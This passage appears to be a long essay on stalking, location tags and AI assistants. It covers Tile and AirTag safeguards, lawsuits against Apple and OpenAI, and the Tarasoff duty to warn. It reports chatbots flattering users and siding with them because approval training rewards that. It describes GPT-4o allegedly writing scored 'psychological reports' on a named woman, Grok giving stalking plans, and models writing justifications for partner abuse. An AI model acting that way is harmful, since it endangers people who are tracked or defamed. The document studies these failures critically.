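Tile, which has sold tags for longer than Apple, offers an Anti-Theft mode that lets customers hide a tag from the feature people use to scan for unknown Tiles. To discourage stalkers, Tile requires anyone who turns the mode on to verify their identity and agree to a $1 million penalty if a court convicts them of using a tag to stalk someone. *Security and Privacy Analysis of Tile's Location Tracking Protocol* (2025) examines this attempt at accountability and finds several ways to attack the privacy and security of Tile's users.

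The threat of a penalty may deter some owners, but it works only if the target finds the tag. Anti-Theft mode makes that less likely, so it weakens the evidence needed to impose the penalty. The researchers also consider whether such networks can prevent someone from framing an innocent owner by making the owner's tag seem to be following people. If they can't, a large penalty is dangerous.

Where the two uses conflict, warning the person tracked should come first. The courier may lose her bicycle if the thief is warned, but she is no worse off than if she had never bought a tag. Without a warning, Mara may lose her only protection, which is that Tom doesn't know her address. Ordinary owners also lose fairly little, since most people buy tags to find things they have mislaid, and then there is no one to alert. Warnings sometimes prevent theft, too. *AirGuard* describes thieves who put tags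 on expensive cars so that they can come back later to steal them, and an alert warns the car's owner in time.

### Broadcasts that only a companion can link

Eldridge and colleagues wanted to stop the shopping centre from following a tag without also hiding the tag from its target. They designed a tag whose broadcasts look unrelated until a receiver has collected nearly all of them over an hour. Mara's phone can link the broadcasts because it is next to the tag for hours, while a receiver in a doorway picks up only a few as the tag goes by.

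The method builds on secret sharing, in which someone splits a secret into pieces that are useless until enough of them come together. Here is a toy version. A tag's secret identifier is 7, and the tag secretly picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7:

$$y = 7 + 3x$$

With each broadcast, the tag sends one randomly chosen point on this line. Other tags nearby have lines of their own and send points too, and no point carries a label. Suppose Mara's phone collects these eight:

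$$(1,10)\;\;(2,13)\;\;(3,5)\;\;(4,19)\;\;(5,22)\;\;(6,12)\;\;(7,30)\;\;(8,31)$$

Five of them, at $x = 1, 2, 4, 5$ and $8$, lie on one line. No other line passes through three or more of the points. So her phone can tell that those five came from the same tag, follow the line back to the axis and read off the identifier, 7. It can then use the identifier to contact the tag and help her find it.

A receiver in a doorway might pick up only $(4,19)$, $(5,22)$ and $(6,12)$. Any two points lie on a line, so each of the three pairs gives a different line, and the receiver can't determine which pair, if any, came from a single tag.

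The real scheme uses curves that take far more points to determine. In one version, the tag sends a new point every minute and repeats it about 15 times, so a phone rarely misses one. A phone that collects 59 of the 60 points in an hour can identify the tag. Anyone who has collected 41 or fewer can't tell that any two of them came from the same tag. With 42 to 58 points, the scheme guarantees neither result. A phone can run the calculation. With three stalking tags nearby, it took about two seconds on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap hobbyist computer, and about a tenth of a second on a laptop.

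| | AirTag away from its owner | Eldridge and colleagues' one-minute version |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier changes | every 24 hours | every minute |
| A passing receiver can link broadcasts | after hearing two | not with 41 minutes' worth or fewer |
| The target's phone can identify the tag | yes, after a delay that Apple sets | yes, after about an hour |

An employer with a receiver beside someone's desk could still identify that person's tag, because the tag keeps the same curves for 24 hours and the limit of 41 applies to that whole day. So could companies that pooled data from enough receivers. The designers also have to decide in advance how many stalking tags a phone can handle at once. They chose three, so a target with four on her would detect none of them. They reasoned that a four-pack of AirTags costs $99, about the same as a stand-alone GPS tracker, so a stalker willing to spend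 that much could buy a tracker instead. That's a sensible place to stop, but it also means that better alerts could push some stalkers towards devices that a phone can't detect.

Even if the scheme works perfectly, an hour is long enough for Kirkman to drive home. The scheme mainly lets targets get a warning without owners giving up as much of their own privacy. It doesn't help the courier, because the thief also spends an hour next to the tag.

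### A duty to someone who never bought the product

Apple argued in Hughes that misuse of an AirTag is the fault of the person who misuses it, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Many MacRumors readers agreed, and one asked whether people could sue a shop for selling a kitchen knife. Kirkman hadn't bought an AirTag or agreed to anything with Apple, so it isn't obvious that Apple owed him anything.

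Chhabria started from California's general rule that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others. On that view, Apple has to show why the law should make an exception, and Kirkman doesn't have to show that Apple took on a special duty to him. The duty can also cover harm that reaches people through somebody else. In an earlier case, California's Supreme Court held that a company had a duty to the families of workers who came home with asbestos on them, though the families had never entered the plant.

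Apple relied on *Modisette*, a case about a driver who was using FaceTime on an iPhone and caused a crash. The court there excused Apple from any duty to design phones that prevent distracted driving. Chhabria thought that AirTags were different in several ways:

- A phone does many things, and distraction is a side effect of them. The only function of a tracking device is to track, and the harm comes "directly from the tracking device performing that function".
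- If phone makers were liable for distraction, makers of maps and cosmetics might be too. A duty to guard against stalking wouldn't spread to other products in the same way.
- California lets people use phones in cars under some conditions, but no state policy encourages tracking people without their consent.
- The maker controls the design and profits from every sale, including sales to stalkers, while the target has almost no say.

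The knife comparison fails partly because of the third and fourth points. People can see a knife coming, and its maker can do little to make it safer for bystanders, whereas an AirTag's maker decides whether the person being tracked finds out about it.

Judge Chhabria called the question close. The duty is only to take reasonable care, so Apple could still win by showing that its safeguards were good enough. In March 2024 he let three Californians' claims for negligence and defective design go ahead. In November he dismissed some of the claims from other states, but kept the negligence claims and found that most plaintiffs had plausibly linked their injuries to the product, according to Midpage's *Hughes v. Apple, Inc* (2024). One father had found an AirTag sewn into his son's Batman doll after hearing it beep, and Chhabria held that his complaint didn't connect his distress to any defect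 in the product.

In March 2026 the judge refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone whom stalkers had tracked with AirTags. He reasoned that state laws and stalking incidents differ, and that the named plaintiffs couldn't show that anyone was likely to track them with an AirTag again. *Apple AirTag Plaintiffs Can't Get Class Cert. In Tracking Suit* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he compared the case to the litigation over assaults by Uber drivers, in which people sue separately. More than 30 individual lawsuits followed. Tile has faced a similar suit since 2023, much of it about whether the plaintiffs had agreed to private arbitration instead of court.

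These rulings support the principle that a company can owe care to someone who never bought its product, if the company can foresee that the product will be used against her and is in a good position to reduce the danger. They don't establish that Apple was careless. The duty of care doesn't depend on whom the company works for, so it gives Mara more protection than agency law, under which the researcher in the library owed her nothing because he worked for Tom.

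### An assistant that sends no signal

Now suppose Tom never buys a tag. His assistant looks at a photo one of Mara's friends posted, recognises the bakery behind her, compares it with two older pictures and works out which street she lives on. Mara wouldn't find anything if she searched her car, and her phone can't warn her because there is no tag nearby for it to detect.

Eldridge and colleagues' cryptographic scheme doesn't carry over to Tom's assistant. It works because following someone with a tag means staying near her for a long time, whereas the assistant needs a few seconds and can do the work in a data centre in another country. Mara can't disable the assistant by taking out a battery, as she could with a tag, and deleting her own posts doesn't remove her friend's. *PrivacyShield* proposes protecting targets by relaying a hidden tag's signal to other places, so that the finding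 network reports the wrong location. The closest equivalent here would be for Mara and her friends to keep posting misleading pictures, which is a lot to ask of them.

So any notice about an inference would have to come from the developer, which would need to know which Mara is in the photo and how to reach her. Apple never needs to know who Mara is, because her phone detects a tag by itself. The developer would have to keep more information about people who never signed up, and it might still warn the wrong person.

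It is harder to predict whether the developer would have a legal duty to Mara. Chhabria's strongest point was that a tracking device only tracks. Most people use a general assistant for email and travel, which makes it closer to the iPhone in *Modisette*, and Chhabria noted that the same factors could lead to a different result for another product. A court might be more willing to recognise a duty covering one feature, such as regular reports on where a named person is, than one covering the whole assistant.

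In other respects the case against the developer is stronger. The driver in *Modisette* chose to look at the screen while driving, whereas the assistant locates the person itself. Apple couldn't remotely switch off the tag under O'Neill's car, but a developer can stop its assistant at any time. The developer can also see a request before the assistant answers it, while Apple sells a tag without knowing where it will go.

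The duty could therefore apply to assistants even though the alert doesn't. An AirTag has to track to be useful, so most of Apple's safeguards start after the tracking has begun. An assistant's developer can act earlier, by having the assistant decline to work out the street. Acting early matters more with an assistant than with a tag, because Tom needs to read the street's name only once.

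## Judging a target from the owner's word alone

Suppose a developer has its assistant decline to work out which street a frightened woman lives on. To follow that rule, the assistant has to know that she is frightened, and Tom is unlikely to mention it. He may say that Mara is going through a hard time and needs him, or that she still has his dog, and the assistant can't call her to check.

An AI normally has a one-sided account, meaning that everything it knows about the target comes from the owner. *TrustMI* lists typical requests that rest on one, such as a complaint to the landlord about a neighbour, a note to a child's teacher, or a letter demanding a deposit back that relies on the tenant's account of how clean the flat was. An assistant that wouldn't help until it had heard from the neighbour would be useless, and few human friends would insist on that either. But a friend may have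 met the neighbour, or may remember hearing a different account last month.

An AI can help an owner without taking the owner's word about someone. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a reference letter saying that a young man applying for a forestry grant handled a community garden's seed money honestly. In the trusting reply, the AI promises a letter that praises his integrity, while in the distrustful reply it promises one that mentions his experience managing the money but doesn't vouch for his honesty.

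The researchers used 2,000 conversations with paired replies like these to find patterns in six models' internal activity that make a model rely more or less on what it is told. Pushing the models towards distrust made them safer when they worked as agents. For example, Llama-3.1-70B's score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 25.5% to 11.2%. At that strength, some models also got worse at harmless tasks, though a weaker push reduced performance only slightly. The results don't separate requests that affect a third party from those that don't, so they don't show whether a more distrustful assistant would treat Mara any better. They do suggest that developers could adjust how much an assistant trusts its owner, but Mara may be an owner too, and she needs her assistant to believe her.

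### How approval becomes a verdict

Many developers train their models partly on what users like. They collect ratings, such as a thumbs-up, and adjust the model so that it gives more replies of the kinds that people rate well. Suppose Tom complains that Mara has stopped answering him, and the model could reply in one of two ways:

- It could side with him and say that Mara is punishing him with silence, which is manipulative.
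- It could hold back and say that he sounds hurt, but that it has heard only his side and she may want to be left alone.

Say that people in Tom's position approve of the first reply 80% of the time and the second 60% of the time. A common training method maximises approval but penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started. If the training works perfectly, it ends at

$$\frac{P(\text{side})}{P(\text{hold back})} = \frac{P_0(\text{side})}{P_0(\text{hold back})} \times e^{(0.8 - 0.6)/\beta}$$

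where $P_0$ is the probability before training and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. If the model began by choosing each reply half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last factor is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the model ends up siding with Tom about 88% of the time. A gap of 20 points in approval has become a gap of 76 points in behaviour.

The result is the same whether or not Mara is manipulative. Training on approval can also lead a model to flatter people about their arithmetic, but another rater can check the sum and mark the reply down. The people who rate the reply about Mara have never met her, so nobody can correct it.

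Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it was "overly flattering or agreeable". The company later said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable replies.

### Doe v. OpenAI

On 9 April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco over what GPT-4o had allegedly written about her. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on her behalf, contains allegations, not findings. It describes her ex-boyfriend as a 53-year-old entrepreneur who used GPT-4o so heavily that he came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied by email that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

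He wrote that ChatGPT used to call him "metabolically broken" but came to agree with him after thousands of hours of his input. Chatting doesn't retrain the underlying model, but an assistant that draws on past conversations can end up relying mostly on material from one person. If so, the owner's persistence can make the assistant more likely to agree with him within that account, much as approval can in training.

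After Doe ended the relationship, Edelson PC alleges, the man used GPT-4o to interpret the breakup, and it generated dozens of psychological reports on her. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and gave her 26%. Another rated her on twelve kinds of behaviour and also gave her 26%, which it equated to a D-minus. The reports described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". They also claimed to offer analysis worth $3,000 an hour and named a clinical citation style that doesn't exist.

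Doe says he sent this material to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. A report with headings, a scoring table and a percentage is harder to dismiss than an angry email from somebody's ex, especially for a client who has never met either of them.

OpenAI had some warning, according to Edelson PC. On 28 August 2025 it deactivated the man's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal. The next day it restored the account and apologised. Two days later, he sent its safety team a link to one of the reports, which had Doe's full name in the title. Doe reported him on 13 November. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and then, she says, never wrote again. He then threatened her by voicemail and text. In January 2026 police arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly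 weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, then in April ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility. Doe argues, among other things, that OpenAI should have warned her.

Doe hadn't seen the chat logs when she sued. According to a footnote, her lawyers relied on the reports and letters the man sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, emails he copied her on, and changes in his beliefs and behaviour. So the complaint can't show what he typed. He may have told his story and asked for an assessment, in which case GPT-4o judged a woman it had never heard from. Or he may have dictated the conclusions and had it put them in clinical language. Doe would have suffered the same humiliation either way, but GPT-4o would have shown poor judgement in the first case and failed to refuse a ghostwriting request in the second. The complaint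 is also a one-sided account, since the man isn't a party to the case.

OpenAI said that it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend*. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* adds that OpenAI said it suspended them on 8 April, when it was "first informed of the situation". That is hard to reconcile with Doe's report the previous November, unless "the situation" meant the man's release. In the week after Doe sued, the judge ruled that the account should stay blocked and ordered OpenAI to give the chat logs to her lawyers by 17 April. The ruling dealt with the immediate danger but did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame. The logs should show which kind of failure this was.

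Edelson PC suggests several safer designs, including one in which the model declines to characterise real, named people. That would have prevented the reports. It would also stop a woman from getting help with a court statement about a violent husband, because the statement has to name and describe him. A narrower rule against grading someone's character would have prevented the scores and still let her get that help.

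### What 96 to 26 is worth

A score in the owner's favour is evidence only if the model is less likely to give it when the owner is in the wrong. Suppose Tom and Mara are equally likely to be right about their breakup, and the model sides with whoever is typing 95% of the time, whether or not they are right. If it produces a report in Tom's favour, the chance that he is right is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 0.5$$

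which is what it was before anyone read the report. Mara could open the same app and get 96% for herself. If the model sided with owners who were in the wrong only 60% of the time, a favourable report would raise the chance that Tom is right to $0.95/(0.95 + 0.60) \approx 0.61$. That's still a poor reason to write to her employer.

A developer can measure this by describing the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and checking whether the AI sides with the narrator both times. Mara's colleagues can't run that test because they receive only the score.

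### A pop star, a wife and a stranger

An assistant that accepts the owner's story may also act on it. In late 2025, Harrison Dupré reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* that Futurism had asked several chatbots for help with following people. Grok produced a staged plan for stalking an ex and an "action plan" for running into a classmate outside lessons. It refused to help the user meet an athlete at his home, but gave information about the house anyway. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI resisted the same requests and sometimes encouraged the user to seek mental healthcare.

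These tests were informal, and Futurism doesn't report how many times it tried each request, so they show that Grok would do this but not how often. In one test, Grok had little to go on except the tester's own account. The tester told Grok that a world-famous pop star was their girlfriend and complained that she had been ignoring them. Grok didn't question the relationship. It said she was worn out from touring and would soon be in touch, and when the tester asked about surprising her, it sent links to hotels where it said she was staying.

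Almost anyone would have doubted that claim, so a chatbot that accepted it would be unlikely to question Tom when he says Mara still loves him. Grok also explained away the star's silence. A target who wants no contact may show it only by staying silent, and in a one-sided account the owner decides how to interpret that silence.

Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, tested chatbots more systematically. In December 2025 they asked six systems to write a man's justification for abusing a woman digitally, for example by tracking her or threatening to expose her. They varied the relationship in five ways, and the type of abuse, the history of consent and the strength of her resistance in four ways each. With five wordings of every scenario, that came to

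$$5 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 5 = 1{,}600$$

prompts per system. Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash refused fewer than 1% of them. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most, but their failures followed a pattern:

| | ChatGPT 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, all prompts | 91.1% | 96.6% |
| Complied when she was his wife or lived with him | 15.3% | 9.4% |
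| Complied when she was a stranger | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Complied when she showed only implicit discomfort | 20.5% | 7.3% |
| Complied when she had blocked him, reported him or consulted a lawyer | 9.0% | 0.3% |

To isolate the effect of the relationship, Lyu and colleagues then built 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in the words describing the woman. When the prompt described her as the man's partner instead of a stranger or acquaintance, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers had deliberately chosen more of the scenarios in which systems had already failed, so these multiples don't measure how common the problem is in everyday use.

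Every scenario included some sign that the woman objected, from silence to seeing a lawyer, but the systems still protected her less well if she was married to the man than if she had never met him. The relationship might reasonably matter if it made consent more likely, since plenty of couples share their locations, but here the systems didn't have to guess what she wanted. One possible explanation for the difference is that stories about couples in the training text mix affection and control so thoroughly that a model has trouble separating them.

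All six systems could recognise the problem when prompted to. They refused almost every request that came with a notice that it would be judged under the EU's directive on violence against women. Criticising them afterwards had much less effect. The systems agreed every time that they had done wrong, but in fresh conversations a week later Claude complied again with all 54 of the prompts it had failed on, and ChatGPT with 140 of its 142. Tom's assistant may therefore concede that a message to Mara was controlling and still write a similar one the next day.

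The study covers only English, and newer models have replaced several of these systems. It also measures whether a system will write the justification, not whether anyone would use it.

### Survivors ask about spyware too

People who are being tracked often ask about tracking in the same words as the people tracking them. A woman who fears that her husband has put spyware on her phone will ask what it can see, whether it shows up in the settings and whether it survives a reset, and a man who has installed spyware would want to know the same things. After results like these, a developer might want its assistant to treat every question about tracking as suspect, but the assistant would then treat targets' questions as suspect too.

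In October 2026 Digital Trends ran an article about this, Mehrotra's *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers* (2026). It is probably about a study from New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, because the chatbots in its tags match the ones in the study. NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, seems to have announced the same research with a headline about survivors instead, *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*.

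Both headlines fit the study, though most of it is about survivors. For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions from earlier research, Reddit and Quora and narrowed them down to 193. A survivor might ask 139 of these, and the other 54 seemed to come from someone who wanted to spy. The researchers put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots built for people facing partner violence. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

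Experts checked 268 of the answers to survivors against advice from survivor-support organisations. According to the paper's results section, 86% were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, though its introduction gives 81%. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee, and the specialised chatbots did no better overall than the general ones.

Many of the mistakes came from giving ordinary security advice to someone whose attacker may live with her. In 21 answers, the chatbots recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, against threats it doesn't stop, such as spyware already on the phone. In 19, they suggested securing the home wifi, although the abuser might share the home or already have spyware on a device. They failed to warn that changing something could make the abuser escalate 80 times, and failed to advise against tipping him off while she collected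 evidence 88 times.

Prakash and colleagues also asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse how confident they would be in following the advice. Aimee got the highest average rating, 2.35 out of 3, although the experts had found its answers unsafe most often. Its lead over Claude and GPT-4o wasn't statistically significant. The survivors also rated the answers that experts considered perfect about the same as the others, but that comparison is weak because there were only 22 perfect answers. Still, the ratings suggest that training on approval can fail survivors too, because they can tell whether an answer is clear and kind but may not be able to tell whether it is safe.

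All four chatbots also gave some help to people who seemed to want to spy. Ruth and Aimee, the two built for survivors, answered about two-thirds of these people's questions. A chatbot designed for survivors may be especially likely to treat a user as one, though the study didn't test this explanation.

None of the four refused a survivor, so this study doesn't show over-refusal. But it used models from 2024 and 2025, and PrincipalBench found that newer ones refused most of its legitimate requests. Stricter rules about spyware could easily have the same effect. A survivor who is refused has few other places to go. The researchers know of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in this kind of abuse, and people who turn to search engines and forums often find wrong or dangerous advice.

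A refusal may also sound like disbelief. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) notes that others often blame women in controlling relationships, and that the women come to blame themselves for resisting. It imagines a woman whose partner wants to see her location at all times and who asks a chatbot for help that would put her self-blame into writing. Her account is also one-sided, but it favours her partner. An assistant that simply trusted her might help her apologise for wanting privacy. It would serve her better by accepting the facts she reports and questioning her conclusion that she is at fault.

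### The same words from Mara and from Tom

Suppose two assistants receive the same two requests, one from Mara and the other from Tom:

| The request | Mara's reason | Tom's reason |
|---|---|---|
| "My ex scares me. How do I check a phone for a tracking app?" | to find the one he installed | to learn whether she would find it |
| "My ex scares me. Which street should I stay away from?" | to stay away from it | to go there |

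An AI can't tell Tom from Mara by their words or by how sincere they are. In an email to OpenAI, Doe's ex-boyfriend wrote that one of his reports grew out of "the greatest relational abuse I have ever been subjected to", and he may well have believed it. A follow-up question would expose owners who admit a harmful aim or let it slip, but Tom can answer it as fluently as Mara can.

A personal AI that can read its owner's messages has an advantage over a chatbot that sees only what someone types to it, because the owner didn't write those messages with the AI in mind. Tom's messages include dozens to Mara that she didn't answer and one from her asking him to stop. Mara's inbox contains the same messages from Tom. The AI can judge better from who keeps writing and who has asked for it to end than from either person's description of the other.

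Even this can mislead. Tom can delete Mara's message or choose not to connect his email. A woman under coercive control may send far more messages than her partner because he demands to know where she is. The assistant also has to read the messages without adopting the owner's interpretation. According to at least one of the reports on Doe, it was based partly on "recorded dialogue", so GPT-4o may have had some of her own words and still treated her concern as abuse.

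When the evidence runs out, the assistant can consider what happens if the story is false. Let $q$ be the chance that the asker really is the frightened one. A full answer is worth $b$ to an honest asker and costs the target $h$ if the asker is lying. Safer help, such as putting the asker in touch with a domestic violence advocate, is worth a smaller amount $s$ to an honest asker and gives a liar nothing. The full answer is better when

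$$q(b - s) > (1 - q)h, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \frac{h}{h + b - s}$$

Here are some invented values:

| Request | $b$ | $s$ | $h$ | Answer fully if $q$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a phone | 20 | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| The ex's street | 20 | 10 | 200 | 95% |

In the Reddit data on stalking described earlier, a language model classified about 92% of the questions about technology as coming from victims. An assistant that set $q$ to 92% would explain how to check a phone and decline to name the street, without deciding whether it was talking to Mara or Tom. The true share of victims may be lower among an assistant's owners than on a forum where most people are seeking help, but the assistant would still explain how to check a phone unless that share fell below 25%.

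The answer about the phone can also favour Mara. The chatbots in Prakash and colleagues' study often left out warnings about escalation and preserving evidence. Those warnings could save her from serious harm and are of little use to Tom.

Whether to tell Mara the street is a harder question, because her life might be in danger. If that raises $b$ to 400 and leaves $s$ at 10, the threshold drops to 34% and the assistant should tell her. But the assistant has only her word for the danger too, and Tom could claim the same. If the assistant lowered its threshold for anyone who described a death threat, it would give Tom Mara's street if he invented one. So the claimed danger can justify faster and more serious help, such as applying for a protective order or getting her to a refuge tonight, but it can't justify giving her the address.

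This rule has a downside for Mara, who may walk down Tom's street by accident because her assistant wouldn't name it. The assistant can at least tell her truthfully that it would give anyone the same answer, so she doesn't take the refusal as a judgement on her story.

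## After refusal: warning the target or telling the police

If an assistant refuses to tell Tom which street Mara lives on, he can still look for her without its help. Suppose he then types that he is going to make her sorry. Even if the assistant refuses every further request, Mara won't know what he wrote.

The assistant can also challenge its owner, Tom, by reminding him that Mara asked him to stop and asking what he means to do. The asymmetric rule forbids the assistant from acting against its owner, so warning Mara or reporting Tom to the police would fall to the developer's staff. Employees can phone a police station, find out whether an apparent threat is a line from a screenplay, and answer for their decision in court.

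Each of these responses costs an innocent owner more than the one before. Suppose that any of them is worth 100 to the target if the owner is dangerous, and costs him $c$ if he isn't. If $q$ is the chance that he is dangerous, responding does more good than harm when

$$100q > c(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > \frac{c}{100+c}$$

| Response | Who does it | What an innocent owner loses | $c$ (invented) | Worth doing if $q$ is above |
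|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | the assistant | a few minutes | 2 | 2% |
| Challenging him | the assistant | some dignity | 5 | 5% |
| Warning the target | the developer's staff | his privacy, perhaps a friend | 100 | 50% |
| Reporting him | the developer's staff | perhaps his job or his liberty | 300 | 75% |

If Tom was only venting, he can say so when the assistant challenges him. But if a company tells Mara that he may be dangerous, he has no chance to explain himself first, and the company can't make her forget what it told her.

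### Tarasoff

In the summer of 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he meant to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers picked him up, decided that he was rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered no further steps to have him committed. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

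Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court began with the general rule that people have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those he endangers. The rule has an exception for anyone with a special relationship to the dangerous person or the victim, and the court held that therapists have such a relationship with their patients. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must therefore use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins", so confidentiality does not override this duty.

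Two judges had doubts that matter for AI. Justice Clark, dissenting, thought that patients who couldn't rely on confidentiality would avoid treatment or hold things back, and that more people would get hurt because of it. Justice Mosk agreed that a therapist who has actually predicted violence must act on the prediction, but he wouldn't have held therapists liable for failing to predict it, because psychiatrists were bad at predicting violence.

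California later kept the duty narrow. In 1980 the same court found no duty to warn where a young offender had threatened to kill some unnamed child in his neighbourhood. The legislature then allowed therapists to be held liable for failing to protect someone only when a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

Moore reported Poddar to the police, but this didn't protect Tarasoff. The officers believed Poddar, and Tarasoff couldn't take precautions because she didn't know about the threat.

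### From a therapist to an AI company

The case for extending *Tarasoff* to an AI company is that the company may be the only one who knows about the threat. A user may tell a chatbot things he would never tell a therapist, and may do so every night for months. If he names his target, she is as identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff was. Warning her or the police would take little more than a phone call, and the company never promised the secrecy that a therapist promises.

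But a therapist has met the patient, has trained for years and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. A company has millions of users, some of whom it knows only by an email address. The "should have determined" test also depends on professional standards, and no profession has standards for predicting violence from chat logs. The court in *Tarasoff* held that even the campus police, who had questioned Poddar in person, had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. An AI company could argue that it is more like the police than like Moore.

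A broad duty might also discourage companies from looking for threats if they become liable only once they detect one.

Mosk's version of the duty avoids most of these problems. Once an employee has read a specific threat against a named person and believed it, the company knows about as much as Moore did, and having many other users is no longer an excuse. A duty limited to what employees have concluded wouldn't punish a company for failing to predict violence. But it would still reward a company for employing nobody to read the chats, so legislators would have to require some review separately.

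### What Doe asked for and what she got

Jane Doe, whose ex-boyfriend sent people ChatGPT's clinical-looking reports on her, makes two claims against OpenAI for failure to warn. Her product liability claim is mainly that OpenAI should have given a general warning that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions about real people. Such a warning probably wouldn't have helped her much, since she had already urged the man to stop relying on ChatGPT. In her negligence claim, she also alleges more specifically that OpenAI didn't warn anyone after its own system flagged his account or after she reported him.

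Neither claim rests on *Tarasoff*. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), the emergency request her lawyers filed the day after the complaint, relies instead on *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001). In that case, an officer made a speeding car pull over in the middle of a freeway, where a truck hit it. The officer owed the people in the car a duty of care because he had put them in danger from other drivers. The application argues that OpenAI likewise owed Doe a duty of care because ChatGPT and the decision to restore the man's account increased the danger he posed to her.

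This is probably the easier argument to win, because it doesn't require a special relationship. But it works only if the AI made things worse. If Tom's assistant refuses to help him and he makes a threat anyway, the developer knows about the danger to Mara but didn't create it, so only a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* would require the developer to act.

Edelson PC's complaint also alleges that ChatGPT acted as the man's de facto psychologist without a licence. This claim is made under California's unfair competition law, but a court that accepted it would find it harder to say that OpenAI's relationship with him was nothing like a therapist's.

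Doe already knew that her ex was stalking her, so a warning would have been useful mainly for information about his plans. In September 2025 he sent her a screenshot of his account that showed two conversation titles, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". She didn't notice the titles at the time, but OpenAI could have read the full conversations.

Her application asked for five things:

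| Doe wanted OpenAI to | What happened in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| keep the man off ChatGPT | OpenAI suspended his accounts, and the judge ordered it not to restore them before a hearing on 6 May |
| make sure he hadn't opened new accounts | OpenAI agreed to take some steps |
| tell her if he tried to get back in | no commitment from OpenAI and no reported order |
| warn other potential victims and the police | no commitment from OpenAI and no reported order |
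| give her his chat logs | the judge ordered OpenAI to give them to her lawyers by 17 April |

Bloomberg Government reported that the 6 May hearing was to decide whether to issue a longer injunction. The court quickly granted what Doe needed to stop the man from using ChatGPT and to investigate him herself, but the reported order did not settle whether a company has to warn anyone.

Even the suspension was controversial. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh pointed out that the man wasn't a party to the case and nobody heard his side. OpenAI mentioned his right to free speech at the hearing and cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Volokh sees no constitutional problem if OpenAI chooses to ban a user,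 but thinks there may be one if a court orders it to. He accepts that an emergency order might be justified for someone another court has found seriously unwell.

Doe's lawyers wrote that complying would not harm OpenAI. That's roughly true, but most of the harm would fall on the man, who would lose his account and the privacy of everything he had typed. The legal test compares the harm to the plaintiff with the harm to the defendant, so his losses don't directly count. They may well be small compared with Doe's fear for her life, but a court should still hear about them.

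In another case, a woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Her case is harder to win than Doe's, because Doe had written to OpenAI and given it the man's name.

### Darren Zhou

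OpenAI did report a user in Florida. In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst, began telling ChatGPT about his breakup with a woman he had dated for six months. He described her hobbies, the places she went and his jealousy of other men. Then he started writing about killing her. Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* quotes one message: "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month."

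In May the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County learned through the FBI that OpenAI had made an emergency disclosure about a man. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports from court records that the disclosure covered about two months of messages. They described an escalating plan for a murder-suicide, with details of his intended victim's schedule and weapons he said he had bought.

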